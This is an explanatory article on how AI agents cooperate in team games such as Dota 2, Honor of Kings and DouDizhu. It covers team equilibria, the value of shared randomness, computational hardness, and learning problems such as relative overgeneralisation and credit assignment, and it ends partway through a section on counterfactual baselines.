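# How AI Agents Cooperate in Team Games: Dota 2, Honor of Kings and DouDizhu

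## What is a team game, and what does alignment between teammates mean?

In a team game, the players on one side share the same outcome, and the players on the other side get the opposite outcome. Bridge, most team sports and many online games are team games. They pose a difficulty for artificial intelligence (AI) that chess and Go do not, because each player has teammates and must choose actions that often make sense only in combination with what those teammates are about to do.

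Much of the research uses three games. Dota 2 and Honor of Kings are video games for two teams of five, and DouDizhu is a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. Learned programs, or agents, have played all three very well for some years. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, beat the reigning Dota 2 world champions two games to none in April 2019. In *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), researchers at the Chinese company Tencent reported that their Honor of Kings agents had won 95.2% of 42 matches against professionals. *DouZero* (Zha, Xie and colleagues, 2021) reports that the DouZero program ranked first among 344 DouDizhu programs on Botzone, an online platform for game-playing programs. A team can get results like these even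 if its members play well only with each other, so a good record against opponents is little evidence of how well an agent would play with a new partner.

### The three games

In Dota 2, the teams defend bases in opposite corners of a square map, and the game ends when one team destroys the ancient, a structure in the other team's base. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Weak units called creeps, which no player controls, walk in a constant stream towards the enemy base. Heroes gather gold from creeps and spend it on items that make the heroes stronger. A game takes about 45 minutes. A team can see only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings, and players call the rest the fog of war. OpenAI Five played a somewhat reduced version, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without the items that let one player control several units at a time.

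Honor of Kings follows the same plan on a mobile phone, with games of about 20 minutes. Its map, as Wu, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Macro Strategy Model for MOBA Game AI*, describe it, has three lanes with three defensive turrets per team in each, four jungle areas where heroes collect gold and experience, and a base for each side to destroy. (MOBA stands for multiplayer online battle arena, the genre to which both games belong.)

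DouDizhu uses one pack of 54 cards, including two jokers, and ignores suits. Each of the three players gets 17 cards. They then bid to become the landlord, who picks up the three leftover cards and leads. The other two players are the peasants. Whoever leads may play a single card, a pair, a run or one of several other combinations. The next player must beat it with a higher combination of the same kind or pass. When two players pass in a row, the third leads again with any combination. Four of a kind (a bomb) and the two jokers together (a rocket) beat every other kind. The landlord wins by emptying their hand first. The peasants win together if either of them does so, so a peasant with a terrible hand can still win by helping the other, as Zha and colleagues point out.

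| | Dota 2 | Honor of Kings | DouDizhu |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a player sees | Whatever is near any unit or building of the team | A close view around the player's own hero, and a minimap of everything near any ally | Their own hand, all cards played so far, and the number of cards left in each hand |
| When players act | All at once, in real time | All at once, in real time | In turn |
| Channel for messages | Voice, text and map signals for people; none used by OpenAI's agents | Voice, text and map signals | None in the rules of play |

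These differences change what it means to cooperate "without communication". Each OpenAI Five hero received about 16,000 numbers at every step, and nearly all of them were the same for the five heroes. Only the terrain near the hero, its previous action and a few derived quantities, such as its distance to each unit, differed. The designers also added a step, the "cross-hero pool", that combines a quarter of each hero's processed inputs across the five neural networks, so that each network's output can depend on what the others received. The heroes therefore shared almost all information about the state of the game, but lacked information about how their teammates would act on it.

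A peasant in DouDizhu also has incomplete information, and can work out which cards the other two players hold between them but not who holds which. Zha and colleagues cite an estimate that the average group of situations a DouDizhu player cannot tell apart contains up to 10²³ of them, compared with about 10⁴ in no-limit Texas Hold'em poker. Turn order helps somewhat, because a peasant sees their partner's last play before choosing their own. In Dota 2, all five heroes on a team choose simultaneously, 7.5 times a second in OpenAI's system. An agent cannot wait to see a teammate's choice, but it can adjust a fraction of a second later.

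### How agents learn to play

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action from what it has observed. In OpenAI Five, the policy is a neural network with about 159 million adjustable parameters that gives a probability for each available action. DouZero's networks estimate how well each legal play would turn out, and the agent chooses the play with the highest estimate. A reward is a number the agent receives during training after it acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. DouZero's agents get one reward, at the end of the game. OpenAI Five's agents received many during the game, for things such as gaining gold and damaging buildings, because a single reward after 45 minutes would give little information about which of some 20,000 steps mattered.

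Self-play is training in which an agent plays against copies of itself. OpenAI Five played against its newest version in 80% of its training games and against older versions in the rest. In a team game, self-play also supplies the teammates, and every hero on OpenAI Five's team used the same policy. An agent trained this way has never had to cooperate with anyone else. DouZero differs slightly in having a separate network for each of the three seats, but the three learn together, and a peasant's partner is always the network for the other peasant's seat.

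Agents can also train with information from the whole team and later act only on their own observations, an arrangement called centralised training with decentralised execution. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) found this arrangement dominant in the games it covered. Tencent's 2020 Honor of Kings system is a clear example. Its training uses a value function, which estimates the reward still to come, to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. The developers gave the value function the full game state, including information hidden from the policy, to make its estimates less noisy. Only the policy runs in a match, so the agents don't use the hidden information during play.

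OpenAI Five fits the label less well. Its value function used the same inputs as its policy, and the cross-hero pool was part of the network that played the matches. Strictly speaking, its five heroes never acted on separate observations, so its record is weak evidence about what agents can do when they do have separate observations.

### The formal model

*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a team game as a tree of positions. At each position, either one player moves or chance determines what happens, with probabilities known beforehand, as in a card shuffle. Private observation is represented by information sets, each of which groups positions that look the same to the player whose turn it is. The player's strategy must therefore be the same at every position in the set. Two peasants in DouDizhu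 who hold different cards have different information sets, even though they are on the same side.

Every end of the game gives each player *i* a payoff *uᵢ*. The players divide into two teams, A and B, and two conditions hold at every end:

- *uᵢ* = *uⱼ* for any two players *i* and *j* on the same team;
- the sum of *uᵢ* over team A = −(the sum of *uⱼ* over team B).

For instance, if each peasant scores 1 for a win, the landlord scores −2. Real-time games can be modelled the same way by dividing time into steps. Within a step, the players choose one after another, but nobody learns the others' choices until the step ends. The team must find a strategy for each member that together maximize their shared payoff against opponents who try to lower it.

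How high that is depends on what teammates may tell each other. Carminati and colleagues let them talk freely before the game but give them no extra channel during it. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2017) sorts team games by whether teammates can communicate before and during play, only before it, or not at all.

### Messages, hints and plans

Explicit communication means sending a message through a channel made for messages. In Honor of Kings, for example, a player can drag a signal button onto a spot on the minimap, and a yellow circle then shows teammates where to go (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*). AI agents can have such channels too. Each of Wu and colleagues' agents predicted which of 144 map regions to head for and received its allies' predictions as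 an input. *Supervised Learning Achieves Human-Level Performance in MOBA Games* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a later Honor of Kings system that removed this exchange, and its agents still played competitively against players of the highest rank. The later system's design also differed in several other ways, so the comparison does not show how much the messages helped.

Implicit communication is information that a teammate can infer from an ordinary action. In DouDizhu, a peasant who passes on a pair of nines may have no higher pair, or may have one and prefer to keep it. The other peasant and the landlord both see the pass and can draw inferences from it. An action can also help a teammate without informing them. If one peasant has a single card left and the other leads a low single, the lead helps even if it reveals nothing new.

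In coordination before play, which the technical literature calls "ex ante" coordination, teammates agree on a joint plan before the game starts and don't communicate afterwards. *Public Information Representation for Adversarial Team Games* (2022) gives colluding poker players and a team of drones facing an adversary as examples. As *Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies* (2021) notes, bridge partners are in the same position during a deal, since the rules forbid them to communicate. They can still take hints from each other's bids and cards. Agents that trained together start the game with something close to an agreed plan, even though nobody wrote it down.

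Carminati and colleagues use a toy game in which teammates combine a hint with a plan made in advance. Player 1 alone sees a randomly chosen number, either 0 or 1, and then announces a number to everyone, truthfully or not. Player 2, who is on the same team, and player 3, the opponent, each guess the original number. The team wins only if player 2 is right and player 3 is wrong. If player 1 always tells the truth, the opponent learns the number too. So the teammates toss a coin in private before the game. On heads, player 1 will announce the true number and player 2 will repeat it. On tails, player 1 will announce the false number and player 2 will guess the other one. Player 2 is always right, and player 3, who doesn't know how the coin fell, learns nothing from the announcement.

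### Three gaps between teammates

Alignment between teammates can mean agreement in their rewards, in what they expect of each other, or in their goals. These categories are only for sorting cases, and researchers use the word in different senses. Li and colleagues describe "aligning" agents' objectives by giving them a common reward. Zha and colleagues ask whether DouZero's play "aligns" with human knowledge, and measure how often it picks the same move as a human expert. In AI safety, the word usually means that a system does what people want.

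In the formal model, teammates have identical payoffs by definition, but the rewards used in training can differ between teammates and from the team's result. In OpenAI Five's reward table, a win is worth 5 to every hero on the team, while each unit of gold is worth 0.006 to the hero who collects it. Early in a game, 1,000 gold would therefore earn that hero a reward of 6 and its teammates nothing. These rewards give a hero an incentive to take gold that a teammate could use better. To counter this, OpenAI pooled the heroes' rewards to a degree set by a parameter called team spirit.

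A subtler case comes from DouDizhu, where each bomb doubles the points at stake. Zha and colleagues trained one set of agents to maximize wins and another to maximize points. The agents trained on wins played bombs aggressively, even in games they were going to lose, while those trained on points played them cautiously. Two peasants trained in these different ways would presumably differ on when to play a bomb, even though both would be trying to beat the landlord.

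**Teammates with the same goal can still follow conflicting conventions.** A convention is one of several possible ways to coordinate, and it works only if teammates use the same one. Suppose that in the toy game player 1 remembers the coin as heads and player 2 remembers it as tails. Player 1 then announces the truth, player 2 reverses it, and the team loses every time. Their rewards are already identical and each plan would work if both players followed it, so changing the rewards would not help. Agents from separate training runs can clash in the same way, and so can people and agents. Gao and colleagues write that the best Honor of Kings agents choose where to go on the map quite differently from humans, and that human players do not immediately understand what the agents are doing.

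**A human teammate may want more than to win.** Gao and colleagues note that the same plan often has different values for different people: killing the dragon may suit two players while a third would do better to clear the top lane. The players in their example all want to win, but a person may also want to practise a particular hero or have their calls followed. The agents in that work choose among proposals from people and other agents by the reward they expect from each. An agent that picks a person's signal goes to the place indicated, then does whatever its own policy favours. That may work well for someone who cares only about the result, but someone who called the team to the dragon in order to fight it gets less than they asked for, even if the team wins.

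A single incident rarely shows which gap caused it. An agent that ignores a teammate's call to go to the dragon may be collecting reward elsewhere, may have learned with partners who handled the dragon differently, or may be right about how to win but wrong about what the caller wanted. A recording of the match would look much the same in each case, so an experimenter has to vary the reward or the partner, or ask the person who made the call.

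## How well can a team do if its members cannot talk?

In the toy game with the announced number, two teammates did not need a private message because they had tossed a coin together beforehand. Game theorists have studied how much such a coin helps in general by comparing what a team can guarantee when its members randomise independently, when they randomly draw a joint plan before play, and when they can talk throughout. A guarantee here is an average payoff that the team can secure against any opponent, including one who knows the team's method but not the results of its random draws.

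### Three benchmarks

Take a team of *t* members facing one opponent. Let *xᵢ* stand for member *i*'s strategy, *y* for the opponent's, and *U* for the team's average payoff. If the members can agree on strategies in advance but must each toss their own coins, the most they can guarantee is

*V*(independent) = max over *x₁*, …, *xₜ* of min over *y* of *U*(*x₁*, …, *xₜ*, *y*).

Strategies that reach this maximum form a team-maxmin equilibrium. Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller introduced the idea in 1997. Basilico, Celli and colleagues found in *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2017) that hardly anyone had studied how to compute such an equilibrium.

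Now let the members coordinate before play, so that they can share their randomness. A plan for one member is a complete list of what to do in every situation that member could face. Before play, the team draws one combination of plans, with one plan for each member, from a probability distribution *p*. Each member memorizes their own part. The best guarantee is then

*V*(plan) = max over *p* of min over *y* of *U*(*p*, *y*).

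This is the team-maxmin equilibrium with correlation, or TMECor. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, by Andrea Celli and Nicola Gatti, defines it for games that unfold over several turns. The paper also defines the benchmark for teams that talk, *V*(talk), as the best result a team can guarantee in a modified game where every member immediately learns whatever any teammate sees or does.

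A team that can talk can also stay silent and follow a joint plan, and a team with a joint plan can draw each member's part independently, so *V*(talk) ≥ *V*(plan) ≥ *V*(independent).

### What a shared coin is worth

Suppose two teammates and an opponent each pick 0 or 1 at the same time. The team scores 1 if the teammates pick the same number and the opponent picks the other, and 0 otherwise.

If the teammates independently pick 1 with probabilities *p* and *q*, they win with probability *pq* when the opponent picks 0 and (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) when the opponent picks 1. The product of these two winning probabilities is *p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller of the two is at most 1/4. The best winning probability that independent play can guarantee is therefore 1/4, which the team gets with *p* = *q* = 1/2.

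If the teammates toss a coin in private before the game, both can pick 0 on heads and 1 on tails. They always match, and the opponent picks their number half the time, so the guarantee rises to 1/2. No plan can guarantee more, because the opponent can toss a coin too. The teammates already had the same rewards, so the whole gain comes from each knowing what the other will do. The coin toss must stay secret, because an opponent who saw the result would win every time.

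The gap can be far larger. Basilico and colleagues consider a game in which each player has *m* options and the team scores only if everyone, including the opponent, picks the same one. A joint plan guarantees 1/*m*, while independent play guarantees 1/*mᵗ*, where *t* is the number of teammates. With four teammates and ten options, that is one win in 10 against one in 10,000. They also prove that the first guarantee is never more than *m*^(*t*−1) times the second. Their proof turns any joint plan into independent strategies. One member picks each action as often as they would under the joint plan, and every other member picks evenly among the actions the plan ever gives them. The team then keeps at least 1/*m*^(*t*−1) of the plan's payoff.

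The average loss from playing independently seems much smaller. When Basilico and colleagues generated games with random payoffs, the joint plan was worth only about 1.15 times as much as independent play in large three-player games. But with random payoffs, a mismatch seldom hurts a team as much as it does in the matching game, so this average is weak evidence about games designed around teamwork.

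### When only one teammate knows

A joint plan cannot replace talk when one member learns something during play that another needs. Suppose the opponent places a coin under a cup, heads or tails up. One teammate looks at it but has no move to make, and the other must name the side that is up. The team scores 1 if the answer is right. Guessing at random guarantees an average score of 1/2, and a joint plan does no better because the team draws it before the opponent places the coin. If the teammates can talk, they always score 1. Celli and Gatti use the term "spy" for the teammate who looks. With *m* possible positions instead of two, talk raises the guarantee from 1/*m* to 1.

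The spy is helpless because nothing they do is visible, but a teammate with a visible move can use it to pass on information, as in the game with the announced number. According to Carminati and colleagues, a team that randomises independently in that game averages −1/2, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, so it wins a quarter of the time. With the coin-based code it wins half the time. A private channel could not improve on that, because the opponent guesses the number half the time anyway, so in this game a public announcement and a secret plan work as well as private talk. Signalling is usually harder in real card games, because players have to play a card to hint with it.

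In random three-player games, teams again did only modestly worse when they could not talk. For games with 2,048 possible endings, Celli and Gatti calculated that in the worst case a team that could talk could score more than 45 times as much as one with only a joint plan, but the average ratio in their experiments was below 2.

### Why an equilibrium can be a bad result

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing alone. If all three players in the matching game pick 0, the team scores nothing. One teammate switching to 1 doesn't help, because the two teammates then no longer match, and the opponent is already winning and has no reason to switch. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium worth 0 to the team, although independent play can guarantee 1/4. Both teammates would have to switch together to escape, so learning agents that each improve on their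 own can get stuck there.

Von Stengel and Koller proved that the team-maxmin equilibrium is the best Nash equilibrium for the team. The worst Nash equilibrium can be worse by any factor, and Basilico and colleagues showed that this happens even with two teammates who have two actions each. A TMECor avoids this problem by definition because it is a Nash equilibrium between whole teams, so teammates cannot gain by changing their strategies together.

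*Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2023) points out that when teammates randomise independently, it can matter which side has to commit to a strategy first. In a zero-sum game between two individuals who can both randomise, the order makes no difference. If the teammates in the matching game commit first, they can guarantee 1/4. If the opponent commits first and the teammates know the opponent's strategy, they can always get at least 1/2. With a joint plan, they can guarantee 1/2 in either order.

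### Why the guarantees for self-play fail

Self-play has a firm theoretical basis in zero-sum games between two individuals. A player's regret is how much more they would have earned, over all rounds so far, by using the best single strategy throughout. If two players have total regrets *R₁* and *R₂* after *T* rounds, the averages of their past strategies are within (*R₁* + *R₂*)/*T* of a Nash equilibrium. So if regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the averages converge to equilibrium. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the method behind several strong poker programs, keeps regret low by running a small learner at every information set and combining the results.

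CFR's guarantee requires perfect recall, meaning that a player never forgets what they have seen or done. To apply CFR to a team, one would treat the team as a single player, a coordinator who makes all the members' moves. In DouDizhu, a coordinator for the two peasants would know one peasant's hand when moving for that peasant, but would have to act as if they had forgotten it when moving for the other. Carminati and colleagues show that every team game corresponds to a game between two forgetful players, and vice versa.

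Harold Kuhn proved that a player with perfect recall loses nothing by randomising separately at each decision instead of picking a complete plan at random in advance. A player who forgets can lose a great deal this way, because separate random choices cannot reproduce the correlation between decisions that a single randomly chosen plan can provide. CFR randomises separately at each information set, so when it is applied to a team, the members' random choices are independent of each other.

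Averaging each teammate's play over training also goes wrong. Suppose the teammates in the matching game both pick 0 in odd rounds of training and both pick 1 in even rounds. Each picks 0 half the time on average, and if they play those averages independently, they guarantee 1/4. To get 1/2, they would have to draw one past round at random and both copy it.

*Public Information Representation for Adversarial Team Games* notes that a polynomial-time method exists if teammates merely fail to see each other's actions and all see the same moves by the opponent and by chance. In that case, a shared plan already tells each member what the others are doing. The problem is harder when teammates have separate private information, such as the peasants' hands in DouDizhu.

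### How hard the computation is

Talking improves a team's results and also makes its best strategy easier to compute. A team that shares everything acts as one player with perfect recall, and Celli and Gatti showed that linear programming can then find its best strategy in time polynomial in the size of the game. Without talk, finding a TMECor is NP-hard even for two teammates and one opponent. No known method solves every such game in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

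A team's best reply is hard to find even when the opponent's strategy is fixed and known. Celli and Gatti proved a limit on how closely a fast method can approximate it, and the limit gets stricter as games get longer. For games up to 30 moves deep, no fast method can guarantee more than about 26% of the best payoff, unless NP-hard problems can be solved quickly.

When teammates randomise independently, the team gets less, and its best strategy is at least as hard to compute. The ideal probabilities can be irrational numbers, and even approximating the team's guarantee is hard. Carminati and colleagues proved that when both sides are teams, finding a TMECor is complete for Δ₂ᴾ, the class of problems a computer could solve quickly if it had an instant solver for NP problems. The independent version is complete for a different class, Σ₂ᴾ, where even checking a proposed strategy is hard.

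An ordinary Nash equilibrium is easier to find. Anagnostides and colleagues placed the problem in CLS, a class of problems that a computer can solve by gradual local improvement, though perhaps very slowly. Their gradient-based method finds an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time. That equilibrium may be worth nothing to the team, as the matching game shows.

These results concern the hardest games in a class, so they do not prove that DouDizhu itself is too hard to solve. They do mean that any practical method must exploit some special feature of the game.

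### Ways to compute a joint plan

Column generation works because a team needs few joint plans. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of information sets, but Celli and Gatti proved that at least one TMECor uses no more of them than the opponent has sequences of moves. Their algorithm starts with a list of one joint plan and computes the best mixture for each side, with the team limited to plans on the list. It then searches for the joint plan that does best against the opponent's current mixture, which is the NP-hard step, adds that plan to the list and repeats. When the search finds no new plan, the team's mixture is a TMECor. In an hour, the algorithm could solve random games with a little over 2,000 endings, compared with more than 16,000 for teams that can talk.

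*Public Information Representation for Adversarial Team Games* instead removes the forgetting. It introduces a coordinator who sees only the information that all team members share. The coordinator cannot see a player's hidden cards, so they issue a prescription, which gives an action for every hand the player might hold. In a simple poker game, a prescription might be to bet with a king and check with anything else. The player looks up their own card and acts. The coordinator sees the action and rules out the hands for which the prescription gave a different one. Nobody has to send prescriptions during play, because the team can draw the coordinator's whole plan at random beforehand and each member can then follow it alone.

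This coordinator never forgets anything, so the result is an ordinary two-player game, and its Nash equilibria correspond to TMECors of the original. The convergence guarantee holds again, but the converted game is much bigger. With *A* actions and *S* possible hands there are *Aˢ* prescriptions, or about 3.5 billion for three actions and 20 hands. In a test game with three possible private draws and 14 successive moves by one teammate, omitting hands already ruled out cut the converted game from 1.9 trillion nodes to 8.4 million.

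*Enhanced Equilibria-Solving via Private Information Pre-Branch Structure in Adversarial Team Games* (2024) proposes a different conversion, which branches on the private information teammates might hold instead of on prescriptions. It reports solving four small poker games 168 to 694 times faster than its own re-implementation of the prescription method. Its largest game, a five-player poker game with 1.67 million nodes, took about 40 hours. The paper's theory is hard to accept as it stands, because it implies that the converted game has polynomial size when there are two teammates and a fixed number of turns. An ordinary solver could then quickly find a TMECor in games for which the problem is NP-hard. Either the method covers only easier games, or the converted game is not always equivalent to the original.

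Carminati and colleagues (2026) keep the prescriptions but merge positions. Positions reached through different prescriptions share a single node if the members' common knowledge about the state of the game is the same, because the route no longer matters. The result is a graph instead of a tree, and a version of CFR runs on it directly. For a game with *N* nodes and at most *b* actions at a time, the graph has at most *N*(*b* + 1)^(*k*+1) connections. The information complexity, *k*, measures how much the members' information differs. It is roughly the number of private situations each member could be in, given what the whole team knows, added up over the team. If all members always know the same things, *k* is 1.

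The table compares this method with a recent form of column generation in games where two players team up against a third. Kuhn and Leduc poker are miniature poker games. The times show how long it took to get within 0.001 of equilibrium.

| Game | Nodes | *k* | Merged graph, including time to build it | Column generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 8 ranks | 8,401 | 16 | 71 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
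| Kuhn poker, 12 ranks | 33,001 | 24 | Out of memory | 0.8 seconds |
| Liar's dice, four-sided dice | 524,225 | 8 | 86 seconds | 3 hours 19 minutes |
| Leduc poker, up to 5 bets per round | 1,299,005 | 4 | 29 seconds | More than 6 hours |

The number of nodes doesn't predict difficulty well. The merged graph can handle a game with over a million nodes when each teammate has only a few possible cards, but it fails on a game one-fortieth that size when each has 12 possible cards. Column generation is much less sensitive to the number of possible cards, but it works poorly when there are many decisions.

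### Learning a population of team policies

These methods work only when the game tree fits in a computer's memory. For larger games, Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO) follows the same loop as column generation but replaces the exact search with reinforcement learning. Each side keeps a population of policies. The algorithm finds an equilibrium mixture of the current populations, trains a new policy for each side against the other side's mixture, and adds each new policy to its side's population.

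Team PSRO (McAleer and colleagues, 2023) applies this to teams by training one policy that all members share. *Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how it fails when teammates have different roles. In the paper's example, two teams of two play rock-paper-scissors, and each player picks *a* or *b*. A team plays rock if both players pick *a*, paper if the first picks *a* and the second picks *b*, and scissors if the first picks *b*, whatever the second picks.

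If both teams start by playing scissors, the best reply is rock, which the members can play by both picking *a*. The best reply to rock is paper, but that requires the members to pick differently, and a shared policy gives both the same probability of picking *a*. If that probability is *x*, the team plays paper with probability *x*(1 − *x*), which is at most 1/4, and scissors, which loses to rock, with probability 1 − *x*. It would lose to rock at least as often as it won, so its best option is to play rock too. Training therefore stops with both teams playing rock, and an opponent who can play paper beats them every time. At the true equilibrium, each team plays rock, paper and scissors equally often.

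Sharing a policy does this damage only if the policy's inputs don't distinguish the teammates. A network that also receives the player's role can learn to pick *a* for one and *b* for the other. Liu and colleagues' method, Heterogeneous-PSRO, instead gives each member a separate policy. It trains the members one after another, each taking account of the changes already made, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the team rather than exponentially. They prove that the team's reward never falls from one update to the next, and that the final strategies are less exploitable than Team PSRO's in games with distinct roles. In their experiments, the method converged in small games where shared policies failed.

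The team's reward can get stuck even if no update lowers it. In the matching game, if the opponent and both teammates play 0, the first teammate to update gains nothing by switching to 1 and may keep playing 0. PSRO needs something close to a best reply in each round, and finding one for a team with private information is again the NP-hard step. Reinforcement learning makes it possible to attempt this step in large games but doesn't guarantee success.

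### The distance to DouDizhu and Dota 2

The largest team games in the experiments with exact methods have between one and two million nodes. Two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰ possible endings, but programs have beaten professionals at it by solving simplified versions of the game and refining the solution during play. Carminati and colleagues list adapting these techniques to teams as future work.

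Private information is the main obstacle in DouDizhu. For four-player hold'em in teams of two, Carminati and colleagues put *k* at up to 2,652, because each of the two teammates can hold any of 1,326 two-card hands. The highest *k* their method handled in the games above was 16. DouDizhu has about 59 million possible 17-card hands, ignoring suits, so counting the same way for two peasants gives a *k* of more than 100 million. A coordinator's first prescription would need an entry for every hand the peasant might hold.

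In Dota 2, by contrast, OpenAI Five's heroes had almost the same information, so *k* would be low, but the game is far too long to solve this way. A hero with only two options at each of 20,000 steps would have about 10⁶⁰²⁰ possible sequences of actions. Nobody has computed the TMECor value of either game, so it is unknown how far DouZero's peasants or OpenAI Five's heroes fall short of the best possible team. Researchers have to judge them by their results against particular opponents.

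## Why do learning agents miss the best joint strategy, and what helps?

Learning agents can get stuck in a poor equilibrium, as in the matching game, even when they have no opponent. The standard example is the climbing game, which comes from Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. Two players choose A, B or C at the same time, and each receives the payoff shown:

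| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B | Player 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Player 1 plays B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Player 1 plays C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Two people who could see this table would quickly agree to play A every time. Learning agents start without the table, so they have to estimate what each action is worth.

### The climb from 5 to 7

An agent that uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, keeps an estimate *Q*(*a*) for each of its actions. After playing *a* and receiving reward *r*, it moves the estimate part of the way towards *r*:

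*Q*(*a*) ← *Q*(*a*) + *α*(*r* − *Q*(*a*)),

where *α*, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1. The agent usually plays the action with the highest estimate and sometimes explores by trying another, less and less often as training goes on.

Early in training the partner's choices are close to random, so each estimate drifts towards the action's average payoff against a random partner:

| Action | Player 1's average | Player 2's average |
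|---|---|---|
| A | (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.3 | (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.3 |
| B | (−30 + 7 + 6)/3 = −5.7 | (−30 + 7 + 0)/3 = −7.7 |
| C | (0 + 0 + 5)/3 = 1.7 | (0 + 6 + 5)/3 = 3.7 |

Both players therefore settle on C and earn 5. While exploring, player 1 finds that B pays 6 against a partner who plays C, and switches. Player 2 then finds that B pays 7 against B, and switches too. They both stay on B because a player who tries A alone gets −30. If player 2 mixes only A and B, player 1 does better with A than with B only when player 2 plays A more than 47% of the time, which is far more often than occasional exploration produces.

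Researchers call this effect relative overgeneralisation. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, credit the term to a 2004 work by Wiegand. It occurs when agents prefer a worse equilibrium because its actions do better with arbitrary partners. It requires at least three actions per player. Suppose each player had only two, with *a* the payoff of the best pair, *b* the payoff of the safe pair, *x* the payoff when only player 2 plays safe, and *y* the payoff when only player 1 does. With a random partner, player 1 would prefer the safe action only if *y* + *b* > *a* + *x*, and player 2 only if *x* + *b* > *a* + *y*. Adding these gives *b* > *a*, which contradicts the assumption that *a* is the best payoff.

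The players always receive identical rewards, so no conflict of interest keeps them from 11. Each player's low estimate of A is accurate, given a partner who rarely plays A. The problem is what they expect of each other, and more information about payoffs doesn't solve it. Claus and Boutilier also studied learners that see their partner's actions and estimate all nine payoffs separately, but these learners did little better. They can know that (A, A) gives 11 and still play B, because they weight each payoff by how often their partner has played the matching action.

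Neural networks have the same difficulty. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, ran nine algorithms on 25 rounds of the climbing game, where a perfect score is 275. Four scored exactly 175, or 7 per round, in all five runs. Independent Q-learning had the best average, 195. The spread of its scores fits two runs at 11 per round, one at 7 and two at 5, so a pair of agents sometimes finds the best joint strategy by luck.

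The effect also occurs outside payoff tables. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a task in which two agents control a simulated running robot. High speeds earn a reward, middling speeds incur a heavy penalty, and very low speeds incur a moderate penalty. Agents that fail to get through the middle range may settle for barely moving. An attack on an enemy base in Dota 2 would have a similar structure if five heroes attacking together succeeded but two attacking alone were killed.

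### Changing teammates and shared rewards

Teammates also change while an agent is learning. The usual proof that Q-learning finds the right values assumes that the environment's rules stay fixed, but each agent's teammates are part of its environment. Claus and Boutilier proved that in repeated games with a common payoff, their learners still reach some equilibrium almost surely if they reduce exploration in the right way. They doubted this guarantee would help much in complicated games, because each step toward equilibrium takes longer as the agents explore less.

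Deep learning can make this worse. Many algorithms store past experience and train on it repeatedly, but Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2018) point out in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that some of that experience is obsolete. An agent may be learning to respond to something its teammate stopped doing long ago. Exploration also disturbs learning. If each of *n* agents explores with probability *ε*, at least one explores with probability 1 − (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. For five agents that each explore 10% of the time, that is 41%.

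A shared reward also gives little information about who earned it. Suppose five agents each make a contribution and all receive the sum. One agent is comparing two actions, the better of which adds 1 more to the sum. The other four contributions vary independently, each with variance 1, so together they add a variance of 4 to the agent's reward. After *m* tries of each action, the difference between the two average rewards has an expected value of 1 and a variance of 2 × 4/*m*. For the expected difference to be twice its standard deviation, the agent needs *m* = 32 tries of each action, whereas one try of each would be enough if it received only its own contribution. With a shared reward in a team of *n*, the agent needs 8(*n* − 1) tries of each action, which is 8 in a team of two and 72 in a team of ten.

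Working out which agent's action caused a shared reward is called credit assignment. Rewarding agents separately makes this easier but gives them less reason to help each other, and OpenAI's team spirit parameter sets the balance between individual and shared rewards. More data eventually solves credit assignment in the example with five contributions. It would not help early in the climbing game, where C has the highest average reward even when the averages are measured perfectly.

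### Difference rewards and counterfactual baselines

A difference reward pays each agent for the difference it made:

*Dᵢ* = *R*(whole team) − *R*(team without agent *i*).

In the example above, *Dᵢ* equals agent *i*'s own contribution, so the noise from teammates disappears. The agent still has a reason to help the team. The subtracted term doesn't depend on its action, so any action that raises *Dᵢ* raises the team's reward by the same amount. But calculating *Dᵢ* requires knowing what the team would have scored without the agent. That may be easy in a small simulation, but in a 45-minute game it would mean replaying the match with a hero missing.

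*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) introduced a method, COMA, that estimates the comparison instead. During training, a network called a critic learns *Q*(*s*, **a**), the reward to expect when the team takes the joint action **a** in state *s*. COMA then calculates an advantage for each agent, which measures how much better its action was than its usual behaviour while the teammates' actions stay fixed:

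*Aᵢ* = *Q*(*s*, **a**) − Σ *πᵢ*(*a*′) *Q*(*s*, **a** with *i*'s action replaced by *a*′).

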